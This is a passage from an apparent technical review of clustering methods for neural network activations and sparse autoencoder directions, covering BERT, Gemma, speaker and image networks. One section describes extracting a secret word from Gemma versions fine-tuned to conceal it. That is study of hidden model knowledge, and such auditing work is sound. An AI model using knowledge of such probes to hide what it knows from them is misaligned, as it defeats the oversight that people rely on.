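The first few clusters, which were for the smallest numbers, stayed the same for any minimum cluster size from 5 to 80, although the later ones varied in number and size. Above 80, only three clusters remained, for zero, one, and more than one. By default, the standard HDBSCAN software also uses the minimum size as the number of neighbours for estimating density, so raising it can blur the gaps between clusters as well as exclude small ones.

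The training task encourages these clusters. Shaking the squares preserves their number, while adding or removing squares changes it, so representing number helps the network distinguish the actions. The separate clusters for four, five and six are more surprising, because no training image contained that many squares. Brightness is an unlikely explanation, since the squares in one version of the experiment varied in size and contrast. But Kondapaneni and Perona cite earlier work that found units sensitive to quantity in untrained networks, so clustering the vectors of an untrained network would be a useful control.

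These clusters depend on the vectors' positions, not their directions. The vectors lie almost on a straight line, ordered by number. After centring, points on a line have only two directions, so clustering by cosine would have lost most of the information about number.

### Hidden words

An experimenter can build in only a small part of what a full-sized language model has learned. Rumbelow used 21 versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B-it that Cywiński and colleagues had fine-tuned to play a game like Taboo. Each version gives hints about one secret word, such as *gold* or *book*, without ever writing it. Rumbelow tested whether Exemplar Partitioning could find the word in the activations.

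For each version, she clustered activations from 500 game transcripts at layer 32, with the distance threshold at the 12th percentile. She used only the two formatting tokens that open each of the model's turns, because they are the same in every transcript and so could not themselves reveal the word. She then ran the original model on the same transcripts and listed the regions that contained activations from the fine-tuned version but none from the original. To interpret a region, she ranked every token in the vocabulary by the cosine between its embedding and the region's average.

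In 17 of the 21 versions, at least one listed region had the secret word among its four highest-ranked tokens, and in 12 of those the word ranked first. For *book* and *song*, the best regions had related words such as *novels* and *musicians*, so 19 versions had a region with either the secret word or a related one. Rumbelow found no readable region for *rock* or *salt*, even after trying six other layers.

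She made the list of regions without using the secret word, but she used the word to choose which region to report. That choice can't explain the 17 direct hits. The dictionaries have between 42 and 121 regions, and Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens. If the rankings were random, a given token would have at most about a 1 in 500 chance of appearing in the top four of any region. Knowing the answer matters more for *book* and *song*, because a related word is easier to notice when one knows what to look for.

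To find the secret word without knowing it in advance, Rumbelow tried looking only at the two regions where the fine-tuned version's activations most outnumber the original's. The secret word was among the top four tokens of one of these regions in 13 of the 21 versions. The words this rule missed included *blue*, *cat*, *chair* and *cloud*, whose readable regions contained only 5 to 75 activations, while most of the other readable regions had more than 200. K-means might have missed these small regions too, because it tends to find large groups.

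Rumbelow also varied the threshold for *gold*, *chair* and *smile*, using 60 transcripts for each. At both the 4th and the 8th percentile, the region with the largest excess of fine-tuned activations had the secret word among its top three tokens for all three words, including *chair*, which the rule missed at the 12th percentile with 500 transcripts. The coarser threshold or the different set of transcripts may have caused that miss.

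The choice of layer can matter much more. For *gold*, the word ranked first or second in the best region at layers 28, 32 and 36, but below 8,000th at layers 20, 24 and 40. An analyst who clustered only layer 24 might wrongly conclude that the model had no representation of its secret.

In a separate test, Rumbelow gave the top-ranked region's tokens to a model that had to guess the planted word. The tokens improved its guesses for *gold*, *smile* and *moon* but worsened them for *chair* and *flag*. For *chair*, the tokens were words like *Sure* and *OK*. The clustering can therefore contain the planted word without making it easy to pick out.

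### Belief geometries

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looks for planted shapes instead of a single word. The shapes come from hidden Markov models, which generate a sequence of symbols by moving at random between hidden states that each favour certain symbols. Someone who sees only the symbols can't be sure of the current state, but can give each state a probability. The probabilities add up to 1, so with three states, each possible set of probabilities, or belief, is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Earlier studies found such triangles in the activations of transformers trained on these sequences, and Levinson calls these shapes belief geometries.

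Levinson searches for these groups by clustering the decoder directions of an SAE. K-means can be a poor method for this because directions in the same group can be less similar than directions in different groups. Suppose an SAE has one direction for each corner of two triangles, which lie in separate planes at right angles to each other. Two directions from the same triangle are 120 degrees apart and have a cosine of −0.5, while two directions from different triangles have a cosine of 0.

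With K = 2, the correct grouping has a k-means error of 6, the same as leaving all six directions in one cluster. The best k-means clustering has an error of 4.5, but it puts one direction from each triangle in one cluster and the remaining four in the other.

Levinson instead uses k-subspace clustering, which replaces each centroid with a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space through the origin. It works as follows.

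1. Choose K starting directions that are well spread out. Levinson uses a method called column-pivoted QR, which picks one direction and then repeatedly picks the one with the largest part not explained by those already chosen.
2. Assign each decoder direction to the nearest subspace. For a direction *v* of length 1, the squared distance is 1 − |*Pv*|², where *Pv* is the projection of *v* onto the subspace.
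3. Refit each subspace so that it captures as much as possible of the squared length of its members.
4. Repeat the assignment and refitting until the clusters settle.

In the example, two planes contain all six directions exactly, so the correct grouping has an error of 0. K and the number of dimensions in each subspace both matter, because a larger subspace can fit more directions.

Levinson next tests each cluster for a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. For each token where at least one of the cluster's entries is active, Levinson adds up those entries' contributions to the activation. Levinson then uses a small neural network called AANet to look for a few corners whose weighted averages can approximate all of these sums. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so they could represent probabilities. Levinson fits shapes with two to seven corners and chooses the number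 at the elbow of the error curve, a rule that can be unreliable.

### The planted test

Levinson tested the method on a small transformer trained on five independent processes at once. Three were three-state hidden Markov models, and the other two were "Bloch walks", whose states do not form a triangle. Each token encoded one symbol from every process, which gave a vocabulary of 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 432 tokens. The transformer predicted the next token correctly 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random guessing.

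Levinson trained SAEs with 256 entries on the transformer's activations and clustered their decoder directions. The best settings were six clusters at layer 1, where each process matched a different cluster and the sixth cluster was noise. To measure each match, he used linear regression to predict the true beliefs from the cluster and calculated how much of their variation it predicted on new data (R²).

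| Planted process | R² of its cluster |
|---|---|
| First three-state model | 0.89 |
| Second three-state model | 0.72 |
| Third three-state model | 0.31 |
| First Bloch walk | 0.55 |
| Second Bloch walk | 0.58 |

The average is 0.61. The elbow also correctly gave three corners for the clusters matched to the three-state models. This is good evidence that the method can separate structures that share the same activations, although it recovers one of them poorly.

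However, these results are for the best of many combinations of layer, SAE and cluster count. Judging which is best requires knowing the planted beliefs, so an analyst studying a real model can't choose the cluster count this way. Random groups of SAE entries would also predict the beliefs to some extent, so their R² would be a useful baseline.

### The same method on Gemma

Levinson then clustered the 16,384 decoder directions of a public SAE for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, once with K = 512 and once with K = 768. Clusters averaged 32 directions in the first run and 21 in the second. He selected 13 clusters with promising shapes for further tests, eight from the first run and five from the second. These clusters have 4 to 26 directions each. Eleven appear to have three corners and two appear to have four.

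For comparison, he randomly divided the same SAE entries into groups the same sizes as the real clusters. Only three random groups passed the same screening. Some difference is expected, because k-subspace clustering selects directions that fit in a low-dimensional space and random grouping does not. Running k-subspace clustering on artificial directions without planted groups would be a stricter comparison.

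A triangle can also appear without a mixture of states. Several SAE entries might each cover a different part of one variable, as separate entries for cold, mild and hot weather would cover temperature. Levinson calls this tiling and argues that under it, the best single entry should predict the model's output as well as the triangle's coordinates do, whereas in a real mixture the coordinates should do better.

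To test this, he took the 50 tokens whose predicted probabilities varied most and fitted two kinds of linear model to each token's log-probability. One used the coordinates, and the other used the single best SAE entry for that token. He ran the test on texts near the corners and on texts in the interior of the shape.

| Cluster | Entries | Coordinates better near corners | Coordinates better in the interior |
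|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | Yes | Yes |
| 512_229 | 22 | Yes | Yes |
| 512_471 | 10 | No | Yes |
| 512_504 | 22 | No | Yes |
| 768_596 | 6 | Yes | No |
| Eight other clusters | 4 to 26 | No | No |
| Three random groups | 17 to 51 | No | No |

Levinson's central result is that five real clusters passed and no random groups did, but this is weak evidence because there were only three random groups. If real clusters and random groups were equally likely to pass, all five passes would still fall among the real clusters 29% of the time. The very small p-values for individual clusters (below 10⁻¹⁴ in several cases) don't help much, because the 50 tokens in each test share the same texts and coordinates. Two of the random groups also have about 50 entries, which gives the single-entry model more chances to find a good predictor.

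The test also doesn't fully rule out tiling. Suppose three entries each fire on a different third of the texts, and a token's log-probability is −1, −2 and −3 in the three parts. The coordinates identify the part, so they predict the log-probability with an R² of 1. The best single entry can only separate one part from the other two, which gives an R² of 0.75. The coordinates therefore predict better than any single entry, even though no text is a mixture of the parts. A regression on all of the cluster's entries together would show whether the fitted triangle adds information beyond the entries themselves.

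This problem affects 768_596, the cluster that Levinson highlights. He interprets its corners as third-person, first-person and second-person text. But each corner has its own entry that accounts for 97% to 100% of the cluster's activity there, and the automatic labels for these three entries mention code, charitable donations and conversation. In the interior, the coordinates predict nothing (average R² of −0.003, compared with 0.093 for the best entry). Tiling explains this pattern at least as well as a mixture does.

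Levinson also pushed the model's activations towards a chosen corner and had a second model judge whether the text changed as expected. The cluster scored highest here too, at 0.419, but one of the random groups scored 0.358. The judge could barely recognise the second-person corner in ordinary text.

Cluster 512_181 is a stronger candidate. Its coordinates did better for all 50 tokens, near the corners (average R² of 0.61, compared with 0.54) and in the interior (0.24, compared with 0.16). But its corners have no clear meaning, and Levinson accepts that its 26 entries may simply combine several distinctions. Nobody built a belief into Gemma, so there is no known answer to check the cluster against.

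### Are the directions right before clustering?

Clustering decoder directions is useful only if the SAE has found directions that the network uses. Two sets of simulations check whether SAEs find the right directions, using artificial vectors made from known ones, but neither set includes clustering the results.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) built each 512-entry vector by adding eight planted directions with random positive strengths. In the flat version, the eight came from a pool of 4,096 directions. The hierarchical version had 1,024 families, each with a parent and two children, and each vector combined the parent and one child from each of four families. Sampling weights fell as a power of a direction's rank, so some directions were much more common than others.

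Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest entries for each vector. The dictionaries ranged from 128 entries to the true number of planted directions. A direction counted as recovered if its cosine with some dictionary entry was at least 0.9. They then ranked the planted directions from most to least common and measured how far down the ranking they could go with at least 90% recovered.

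Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that a dictionary that is too small recovers the most common directions and misses the rest. If a direction's sampling frequency is proportional to its rank to the power −α, with α above 1, a dictionary of *m* entries should recover at least about *C* × *m*^(1 − 1/α) directions, where *C* is an unknown constant. For 2,048 entries and α = 1.6, this minimum is only about 17*C*. Peng and colleagues report that the trained SAEs recovered a much larger share of the directions than the theory guarantees.

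Most entries in a smaller dictionary also had counterparts in larger ones. With α = 1.6 and eight active entries, on average between 92% and 99% had a counterpart with similar activations in every larger dictionary. Changing the dictionary size therefore affects the results less than changing K in k-means. But these SAEs had the correct number of active entries, which is unknown in a real network. Peng and colleagues also tried values from 1 to 32 and concluded that the choice matters, though it need not be exact.

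The hierarchical data reveals a problem for clustering even when the SAE works well. If a child direction *d* never appears without its parent direction *a*, the same vector can be written in two ways:

*pa* + *cd* = (*p* + *c*)*a* + *c*(*d* − *a*)

Here *p* and *c* are the strengths of the parent and child. Both versions use two entries, and both entries are active on the same inputs. If the parent and its two children are all at right angles to each other, the cosine between the children's directions is 0 in the first version. It is 0.5 in the second because both directions contain −*a*. The two children might therefore form a cluster in one SAE but not in another that describes the data equally well. To avoid this ambiguity, Peng and colleagues removed the parent's direction before comparing learned children with planted ones.

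A dictionary that is too small can also create such a cluster. If it has only two entries for a parent and its two children, the best entries are each a sum of the parent and one child, and these sums resemble each other because they share the parent. Peng and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the clusters people have seen among real decoder directions.

The second set of simulations had much worse results. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) planted 256 directions in 64-entry vectors, with about eight or fewer active at a time. In some versions, one direction of a pair could appear only with the other. He trained an older type of SAE, which penalises the total strength of the active entries instead of fixing their number. Recovery counted as full only if every planted direction matched a separate dictionary entry with a cosine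 of at least 0.95.

None of the 200 SAEs recovered all the planted directions. Across ten combinations of settings, the average share of planted directions with a match ranged from 0% to 3.6%. The median cosine between a planted direction and its closest dictionary entry ranged from 0.47 to 0.73. A dictionary of 256 random directions would give about 0.34, so the SAEs learned something about the planted directions but did not isolate them.

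Doubling the training time for one combination made almost no difference. Doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 entries raised the matched share from 0.1% to 3.6%. Plascencia then trained another 3,300 SAEs with a more common training procedure, covering every planned combination. The highest average share was 4.6%. A third of these SAEs had only 128 entries, so they could not have matched all 256 directions.

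The SAEs still reconstructed the vectors almost perfectly, but they used about 75 to 123 entries at once on average, more than the vectors' 64 dimensions. With that many entries, many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same data.

The two simulations differ in too many ways to show why one succeeded and the other failed. Plascencia's planted directions were more crowded, his threshold was stricter and his SAEs could use far more entries. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides a closer comparison because it trained several types of SAE on the same artificial data. It planted 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and the correct target of 20 active entries. Three types, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the planted directions. TopK recovered nearly all of them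 in one of the two versions of the data. The type of SAE can therefore greatly affect recovery, even when the dictionary size and target are correct.

This is a concern for Levinson's results because he tested his method with TopK SAEs and then applied it to a JumpReLU SAE for Gemma. The problem may be less serious for k-subspace clustering than for studying single entries. Any two independent directions in a triangle's plane identify that plane, so clustering can still find it when individual entries are wrong, as long as they stay within the plane. Entries that mix directions from different triangles would still cause clustering errors. Repeating the planted test with a JumpReLU SAE would show how often this happens.

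## Do clusters match categories that people have labelled?

Researchers use planted groups to test clustering on small or specially trained networks. For a network trained on ordinary text, speech or images, the closest thing to a known answer is a set of human labels, such as parts of speech or dog breeds. A good match between clusters and labels shows that the network's vectors separate the same categories people do, but a poor match is harder to interpret.

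### Parts of speech in BERT

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) clustered the activations of BERT, a 12-layer language model that Google released in 2018. They ran 250,000 news sentences through it and discarded function words, words that occurred only once and tokens that occurred more than ten times, which left about 210,000 occurrences. They clustered each layer separately with Ward's method and stopped merging at K = 1,000 clusters. The sample was small because Ward's method needs about 400 GB of memory for 200,000 vectors.

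They tried the elbow and silhouette methods, but neither gave a reliable number of clusters, K. They chose 1,000 to avoid both clusters of more than 1,000 tokens and many clusters with fewer than five different words.

They then compared the clusters with standard sets of labels, counting a cluster as aligned with a label if at least 90% of its tokens carried it. The grammatical and semantic labels came from taggers that were themselves built on BERT and trained on hand-labelled text. WordNet and LIWC, a psychological word list, supplied their categories directly.

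| Label set, final layer | Aligned clusters out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 297 |
| Capitalisation | 229 |
| Semantic tags, such as months of the year | 96 |
| CCG supertags (how a word combines with its neighbours) | 87 |
| Chunk tags (a word's place in a phrase) | 63 |
| WordNet categories | 39 |
| First word of a sentence | 35 |
| Shared strings of letters | 20 |
| LIWC categories | 15 |
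| Suffixes | 5 |

The rows overlap, since a cluster of surnames aligns with both proper nouns and capitalisation.

The categories that clusters matched depended on the layer. At the embedding layer, clusters most often matched shared strings of letters. They matched grammatical labels mostly in the middle and higher layers, and the first word of a sentence only in the last layers. Matches with WordNet and LIWC categories were better at the embedding layer and declined after the middle of the network. The labels may cause part of this decline, because a word list gives a word the same categories in every sentence, while later layers can separate its different uses.

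Three annotators also read 279 of the final layer's clusters and judged 243 of them (87%) meaningful, far more than the share that matched any standard label set. Two neighbouring clusters contained decimal numbers, with percentages in one and sums of money in the other. Both align with the part of speech "cardinal number", which doesn't separate percentages from money. Another cluster put *housekeeper*, *maid* and *nanny* together with *mothers* and *aunt*. Dalvi and colleagues interpret this as an association with women that BERT learned from its training text.

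The annotators could invent their own labels, and they ended up with 174. People are good at finding a theme in a list of words, so the 87% would be more convincing alongside the figure for randomly assembled clusters. For 187 of the clusters, the annotators also judged whether merging it with its neighbour in the tree would make a meaningful group, and they found that it would in 142 cases (76%). Many of these clusters therefore make sense at two values of K.

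*Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to seven models, again with K = 1,000 and a 90% threshold. Averaged over layers, the share of clusters that aligned with at least one label was 44% for XLNet, 47% for BERT and 72% for XLM-RoBERTa, a model trained on many languages. The multilingual models cut words into shorter pieces, and up to 48% of clusters matched a shared string of letters, so a higher share of aligned clusters doesn't necessarily mean that these models capture more grammar.

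### How K and the labels affect alignment

Alignment has the same weakness as purity, because splitting an aligned cluster usually produces two aligned clusters. The eight animals and plants from earlier sections show this effect at a 90% threshold.

| K | Clusters aligned with halves | Clusters aligned with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 67% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

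At K = 8, each direction is its own cluster and the ARI is 0, yet every cluster aligns with both sets of labels. A low threshold also inflates the alignment score. At K = 2, half of the animals are birds, so a 50% threshold would count the animal cluster as a match for birds.

Small clusters also align with labelled categories more often by chance. If 60% of the words in a sample are nouns, a random cluster of five words contains only nouns 8% of the time, while a random cluster of twenty words is at least 90% nouns 0.4% of the time. The clusters in BERT averaged about 210 tokens, so chance probably explains few of their matches, but chance matters more as K grows and the clusters get smaller.

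Broader labels also raise alignment. Merging labels can never lower it, because a cluster that is 90% singular nouns is at least 90% nouns, and a single label for all words would give 100%. When Dalvi and colleagues merged part-of-speech tags into nine coarse classes, the aligned share rose from 30% to 50%, and they concluded that BERT had learned the coarse classes. Merging the tags at random into nine classes of the same sizes would show how much of the rise comes from merging alone.

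In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) tried values of K, the number of clusters, from 200 to 1,000 on BERT and found consistent patterns. A pattern can hold at every K even if the percentages change. For example, grammatical labels might always match better in higher layers. Sajjad and colleagues also report that their results were not sensitive to K.

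The percentage of clusters that align with a set of labels depends on the study's methods as well as on the network. Durrani and colleagues used K = 600, a 95% threshold and text from a sentiment task, and found that 27% of BERT's clusters across all layers aligned with chunk tags and 18% with parts of speech. Dalvi and colleagues had found the opposite order in BERT's final layer, where 6% aligned with chunk tags and 30% with parts of speech. The studies differ in K, threshold, text and the layers they count, and it isn't clear which of these causes the reversal.

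### Alignment and coverage

Alignment ignores labels that no cluster matches. If every cluster contained only nouns, alignment with parts of speech would be 100%, although the clustering had found no verbs. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, therefore report a second number:

alignment = clusters with at least 95% of their words in one label / all clusters

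coverage = labels that contain at least 95% of some cluster's words / all labels

Their overall score is the average of the two. Coverage is a lenient measure, since a label with 10,000 words counts as covered even if only one small cluster lies inside it. Hawasly and colleagues reduce this leniency slightly by considering only clusters with more than five different words.

Hawasly and colleagues used these measures to compare three clustering methods, all with K = 600: Ward's method, k-means with ten random starts, and the leaders algorithm. The leaders algorithm groups the vectors in a single pass with a distance threshold, much as Exemplar Partitioning does, and then applies Ward's method to the group averages. Before clustering, they fine-tuned BERT on each set of labels so that its upper layers would sort words by those labels, which a good clustering method should then recover.

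The table gives alignment and coverage in the final layer as percentages. The small samples contain 222,000 to 245,000 word occurrences, and the full data contains 797,000 to 923,000.

| Method and data | Parts of speech | Semantic tags | CCG supertags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward, small sample | 48 / 60 | 47 / 51 | 67 / 23 |
| K-means, small sample | 60 / 60 | 59 / 60 | 71 / 24 |
| Leaders, full data | 62 / 71 | 58 / 61 | 74 / 26 |
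| K-means, full data | 68 / 76 | 68 / 67 | 77 / 26 |

K-means did at least as well as Ward's method on the same data. One likely reason is that Ward's method cannot undo a merge, while k-means keeps reassigning vectors. K-means also needed about 14 GB of memory for the full part-of-speech data, compared with 450 GB for Ward's method on the small sample.

K limits coverage when there are many labels. The CCG data that Dalvi and colleagues used has 1,272 tags. If each cluster matches at most one tag, 600 clusters can cover no more than 47% of them, whatever the network has learned.

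Alignment and coverage can both be high even when each label is split across many clusters. The coverage figures for parts of speech are consistent with a set of 45 tags, so 76% coverage means 34 tags. If 68% of the 600 clusters align, about 410 clusters share those 34 tags, an average of twelve per tag. If 45 equally common tags were each divided cleanly into twelve equal clusters, alignment and coverage would both be 100%, but the ARI would be only 0.15.

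Hawasly and colleagues also applied k-means to Llama-2-7B, a 2023 language model from Meta, without fine-tuning it on parts of speech. At layer 20, alignment was 27.5% and coverage was 55.6%. The comparable alignment for BERT is the figure of at most 23% that Durrani and colleagues found before fine-tuning it on parts of speech, not the 68% in the table. Current language models are far larger than either model, so these percentages may not apply to them.

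Hawasly and colleagues dropped words that occurred fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 times, which left half of the Llama data. Alignment fell to 22.2% and coverage to 28.9%. They conclude that clustering benefits from more data. But the filter also removes the most common function words, so tags for determiners and prepositions lose many of their words and become harder to cover. Clustering a random half of the text would separate the two explanations.

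### Speakers, genders and nationalities

In a tree of clusters, each label can match clusters at its own level, so the analyst doesn't have to fix K. Xu, Wang and Plumbley (2026), in *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition*, did this with a network trained to recognise people by their voices. They clustered the network's vectors for recordings of 40 test speakers, labelled by identity, gender and nationality (12 nationalities in total).

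They compared two ways of building the tree. Single linkage repeatedly merges the two clusters that contain the closest pair of vectors, one from each. HDBSCAN does the same after increasing the distances around vectors in sparse regions. For each label, Xu and colleagues searched the whole tree for the cluster with the highest F-score:

F = 2 × (items in both the label and the cluster) / (items in the label + items in the cluster)

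They then averaged these best scores, giving larger labels more weight. Single linkage on four-second clips did best, with scores of nearly 1.0 for identity and gender and above 0.6 for nationality. Making HDBSCAN's density requirement stricter lowered the score for identity. Shorter clips also gave weaker matches, perhaps because the network recognises speakers less reliably from them. The network's error rate was 2.2% for four-second clips and 22% for clips of a fifth of a second.

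The evidence that clusters match gender is strong. The first large split in the tree separates a cluster that is 98% male from one that is 99% female, although the network was trained to recognise individual speakers.

The score for nationality is much weaker evidence, because it is the best score among thousands of clusters. The cluster that contains every clip scores 0.67 for a label that covers half of the clips. A tree that separated only individual speakers would score 1 for a nationality with one speaker, and at least 0.67 for a nationality with two speakers who have the same number of clips.

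Xu and colleagues also matched clusters with combinations of gender and nationality. They scored these matches by whichever was lower, the share of the cluster's clips that had the label or the share of the label's clips that were in the cluster. The cluster for British men scored 0.59 because only 59% of its clips came from British men, while the cluster for Irish men scored a perfect 1.00.

However, 40 speakers divided among 24 combinations is fewer than two per combination on average, so the Irish cluster may be a single man. Xu and colleagues suggest that the clusters for Irish, British and Canadian men lie close together because of historical and linguistic ties. With so few speakers, the closeness could equally come from a resemblance between a few voices or recordings. Randomly reassigning nationalities among speakers of the same gender and repeating the search would give a chance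 baseline. In *Interpreting hierarchical organisation of speaker embeddings* (Xu, Wang and Plumbley, 2026), the same group again found that single-linkage clusters match identity, gender and nationality.

### Subclasses that the network never saw as labels

Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, tested whether image networks form finer groups than their training labels require. They used three collections of ImageNet images from BREEDS, with 13, 17 and 26 broad classes, such as *dog*, *boat* or *ball*, and four subclasses in each. They trained networks to name only the broad class, then clustered held-out images within each broad class and compared the clusters with the subclasses.

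Most experiments used Ward's method on vectors scaled to length 1. The number of clusters was the number of subclasses multiplied by a factor between 1 and 10, to allow for groups finer than the ImageNet labels. The clusters were scored by purity and adjusted mutual information (AMI), which corrects for chance agreement.

In a preliminary comparison of clustering methods, the clusters matched labelled categories only weakly. Ward's method and k-means both reached a purity of 0.36 to 0.38 on unscaled vectors from the layer before the output of VGG-16, an older image network. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per subclass, and four random clusters of 50 images would have a purity of about 0.31.

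Single linkage, the best method for the speaker network, scored only 0.27. Putting 197 of the 200 images in a broad class into one cluster and leaving the other three alone would give almost exactly the same score. Single linkage works when there are clear gaps between groups, because one chain of close neighbours is enough to join two clusters. The speaker network's training pushed different speakers apart, but nothing in the BREEDS training did this for subclasses. The scoring also differed, since Xu and colleagues could pick a cluster from any level of the tree.

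Nguyen and Kornblith then varied the training.

They reassigned the subclasses of the 13-class collection to broad classes at random, so that one broad class could contain a bird and a vehicle. The clusters then matched the subclasses much better. They suggest that a network learns separate features for each subclass when the subclasses have little in common. But shuffling also makes the clustering task easier, because almost any network separates birds from vehicles better than it separates two kinds of bird. To check whether this explains the improvement, one could cluster the vectors of the network trained on the natural classes within the shuffled classes.

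Networks trained on subclass labels did only slightly better than networks trained on broad labels at clustering images from four other collections: flowers, aerial views of land, cat and dog breeds, and car models. The exception was the cats and dogs, whose breeds overlap with the training subclasses.

Training with squared error instead of the usual cross-entropy loss gave similar clusters in most layers, but worse ones in the last few layers and on the other four collections. A network trained on ImageNet without labels clustered those collections well, though training with labels on the same images did better for breeds and car models.

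In ResNet-50, the match between clusters and labelled categories tended to improve up to the end of the network, while in VGG-16 it peaked at the first of three fully connected layers. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training, moved VGG-16's peak to an earlier layer without raising it.

Clusters from vision transformers matched the subclasses less well than those from ResNet-50. Nguyen and Kornblith describe the ResNets in this comparison as performing similarly, but on the 13-class collection the transformer named the broad class correctly 81% of the time, compared with 92% for ResNet-50. The poorer match might therefore come from weaker training rather than the architecture.

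### Runs that score alike but sort differently

Nguyen and Kornblith also trained each network three times from different random starts. At each layer, the AMI between the clusters and the subclasses was almost the same in all three runs. But for most layers, the ARI between two runs' clusters was low, meaning that the runs grouped the images differently.

Random errors could explain this. Suppose each run sorts images partly by subclass and partly at random, and the random parts are independent. If the subclasses are equal in size, each has one cluster, and errors are spread evenly, the ARI between two runs is the square of each run's ARI against the labels. Two runs that each score 0.3 against the labels would then score 0.09 against each other, while two that each score 0.9 would score 0.81. In the shuffled collection, late layers matched the subclasses well and also agreed across runs,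 which fits this pattern.

Some of the disagreement may come from the clustering rather than the networks. In Ward's method, a tiny change in the vectors can alter an early merge and the later merges that depend on it. Clustering several subsamples of images from a single network would measure this effect.

A good score therefore does not show that any particular cluster is reliable. If someone finds an odd cluster of boats in one network, it should reappear in a second run before they draw conclusions about how such networks represent boats.

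### What a mismatch means

A mismatch can mean that the network lacks the distinction or that the clustering missed it, as with planted groups. With people's labels, it can also mean that the network groups things differently than people do.

A wrong K is the easiest cause of a poor match to check, by trying other values with a score that corrects for chance. But no K will help if other attributes contribute much more to the distances between vectors than the one that interests the analyst. A linear classifier trained on the labels is then a better test, because it can use a direction that contributes little to those distances. Nguyen and Kornblith trained such classifiers to predict the subclasses at each layer. The classifiers' accuracy rose almost steadily with depth, while the match between clusters and subclasses went up and down even among neighbouring layers. So a drop in the match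 doesn't mean that a layer has lost the distinction between subclasses.

When Durrani and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech, the share of aligned clusters rose from at most 23% to about 84%, with the same K and threshold. So Ward's method with K = 600 can find parts of speech when they dominate the distances, which they evidently did not in the original BERT. When they instead fine-tuned BERT to judge the sentiment of film reviews, alignment with parts of speech fell below 5% in the final layers, and some clusters there grouped words from positive or negative sentences. Those layers may still have represented parts of speech, but with less weight.

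The 84% is uncertain, because Hawasly and colleagues found only 48% for BERT fine-tuned on parts of speech, also with Ward's method, K = 600 and a 95% threshold. This gap is larger than any difference between clustering methods in their comparison, and differences in the text or the tagging may explain it.

An analyst who claims that a network has categories of its own needs evidence that they are more than noise. If several networks sorted boats by background instead of by type, their clusters would match each other better than they matched the labels. Most layers in the BREEDS experiments show no strong sign of this, because clusters from different runs matched each other poorly too. VGG-16 trained on the natural classes is a partial exception. Its runs tended to agree most at the first layer, where the clusters match the subclasses poorly, perhaps because that layer groups images by simple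 properties such as colour. An analyst could apply the same test to BERT's cluster of *housekeeper*, *nanny* and *mothers* by training BERT again from other random starts, clustering the new activations, and checking whether those words group together each time.

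## What do clusters of sparse autoencoder directions show?

An SAE is supposed to turn activations into a list of separate features, but dictionary entries for related things often have similar decoder directions. Some entries also make sense only as a set, because the network uses several dimensions to represent one thing and the SAE covers those dimensions with many entries. An analyst who reads entries one at a time will miss such a set. There would be little to cluster if every feature of the network were one direction unrelated to the rest and the SAE found them all, because the decoder directions would then lie almost at right angles.

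### Families of related entries

In 2024, one team ran HDBSCAN on the decoder directions of public SAEs for two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, using cosine similarity. One cluster from the first layer of GPT-2 contains 17 entries, all for compass directions, including one that fires on *northern* and one that fires on *southern*. A cluster from layer 5 has five entries for different uses of the word *side*, and another has entries for the days of the week and one for *Yesterday*.

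The compass cluster groups different words with related meanings. The *side* cluster groups different meanings of one word, so similar decoder directions can come from a shared spelling as well as a shared concept, as with the clusters of stored embeddings in RoBERTa.

HDBSCAN left most directions unassigned. In Gemma, it treated more than 90% of them as noise at every layer. In GPT-2, it assigned only about 35% even at the best layer. The unassigned directions may still be related to others. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 would indicate a relation, but a group with cosines around 0.3 may not be dense enough for HDBSCAN to keep. The team also chose its examples by hand and did not count how many clusters made sense.

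### Why one feature can take many entries

Suppose a network represents the day of the week as a point on a circle. An SAE's strengths can't be negative, but three entries 120 degrees apart can rebuild every point on the circle, with at most two active at once. A trained SAE may still use far more than three.

One reason is the penalty that many SAEs place on total strength. If two entries are at right angles, rebuilding a point of length 1 halfway between them takes a strength of 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total, while a new entry pointing straight at it takes a strength of only 1. Adding the new entry therefore lowers the penalty, even though the first two could already rebuild the point. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of this for a single feature spread evenly over two or more dimensions.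 Their proof does not apply to TopK SAEs, which limit the number of active entries instead.

A limit on active entries can also multiply them. If only one entry may be active for each point on the circle, and *N* entries are evenly spaced, the worst point lies 180/*N* degrees from its nearest entry. The error there is sin(180°/*N*) times the point's length. Keeping it below 10% takes 32 entries, and keeping it below 1% takes 315. For a feature that fills *d* dimensions, with *k* active entries and *k* smaller than *d*, Dalili and Mahdavi show that the number of entries must be at least

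*C* (*t*/ε)^((*d* − *k*)/*k*)

where *t* is the length of the vectors, ε is the largest error allowed and *C* is a constant. With one active entry and three dimensions, the exponent is 2, so an error ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many entries.

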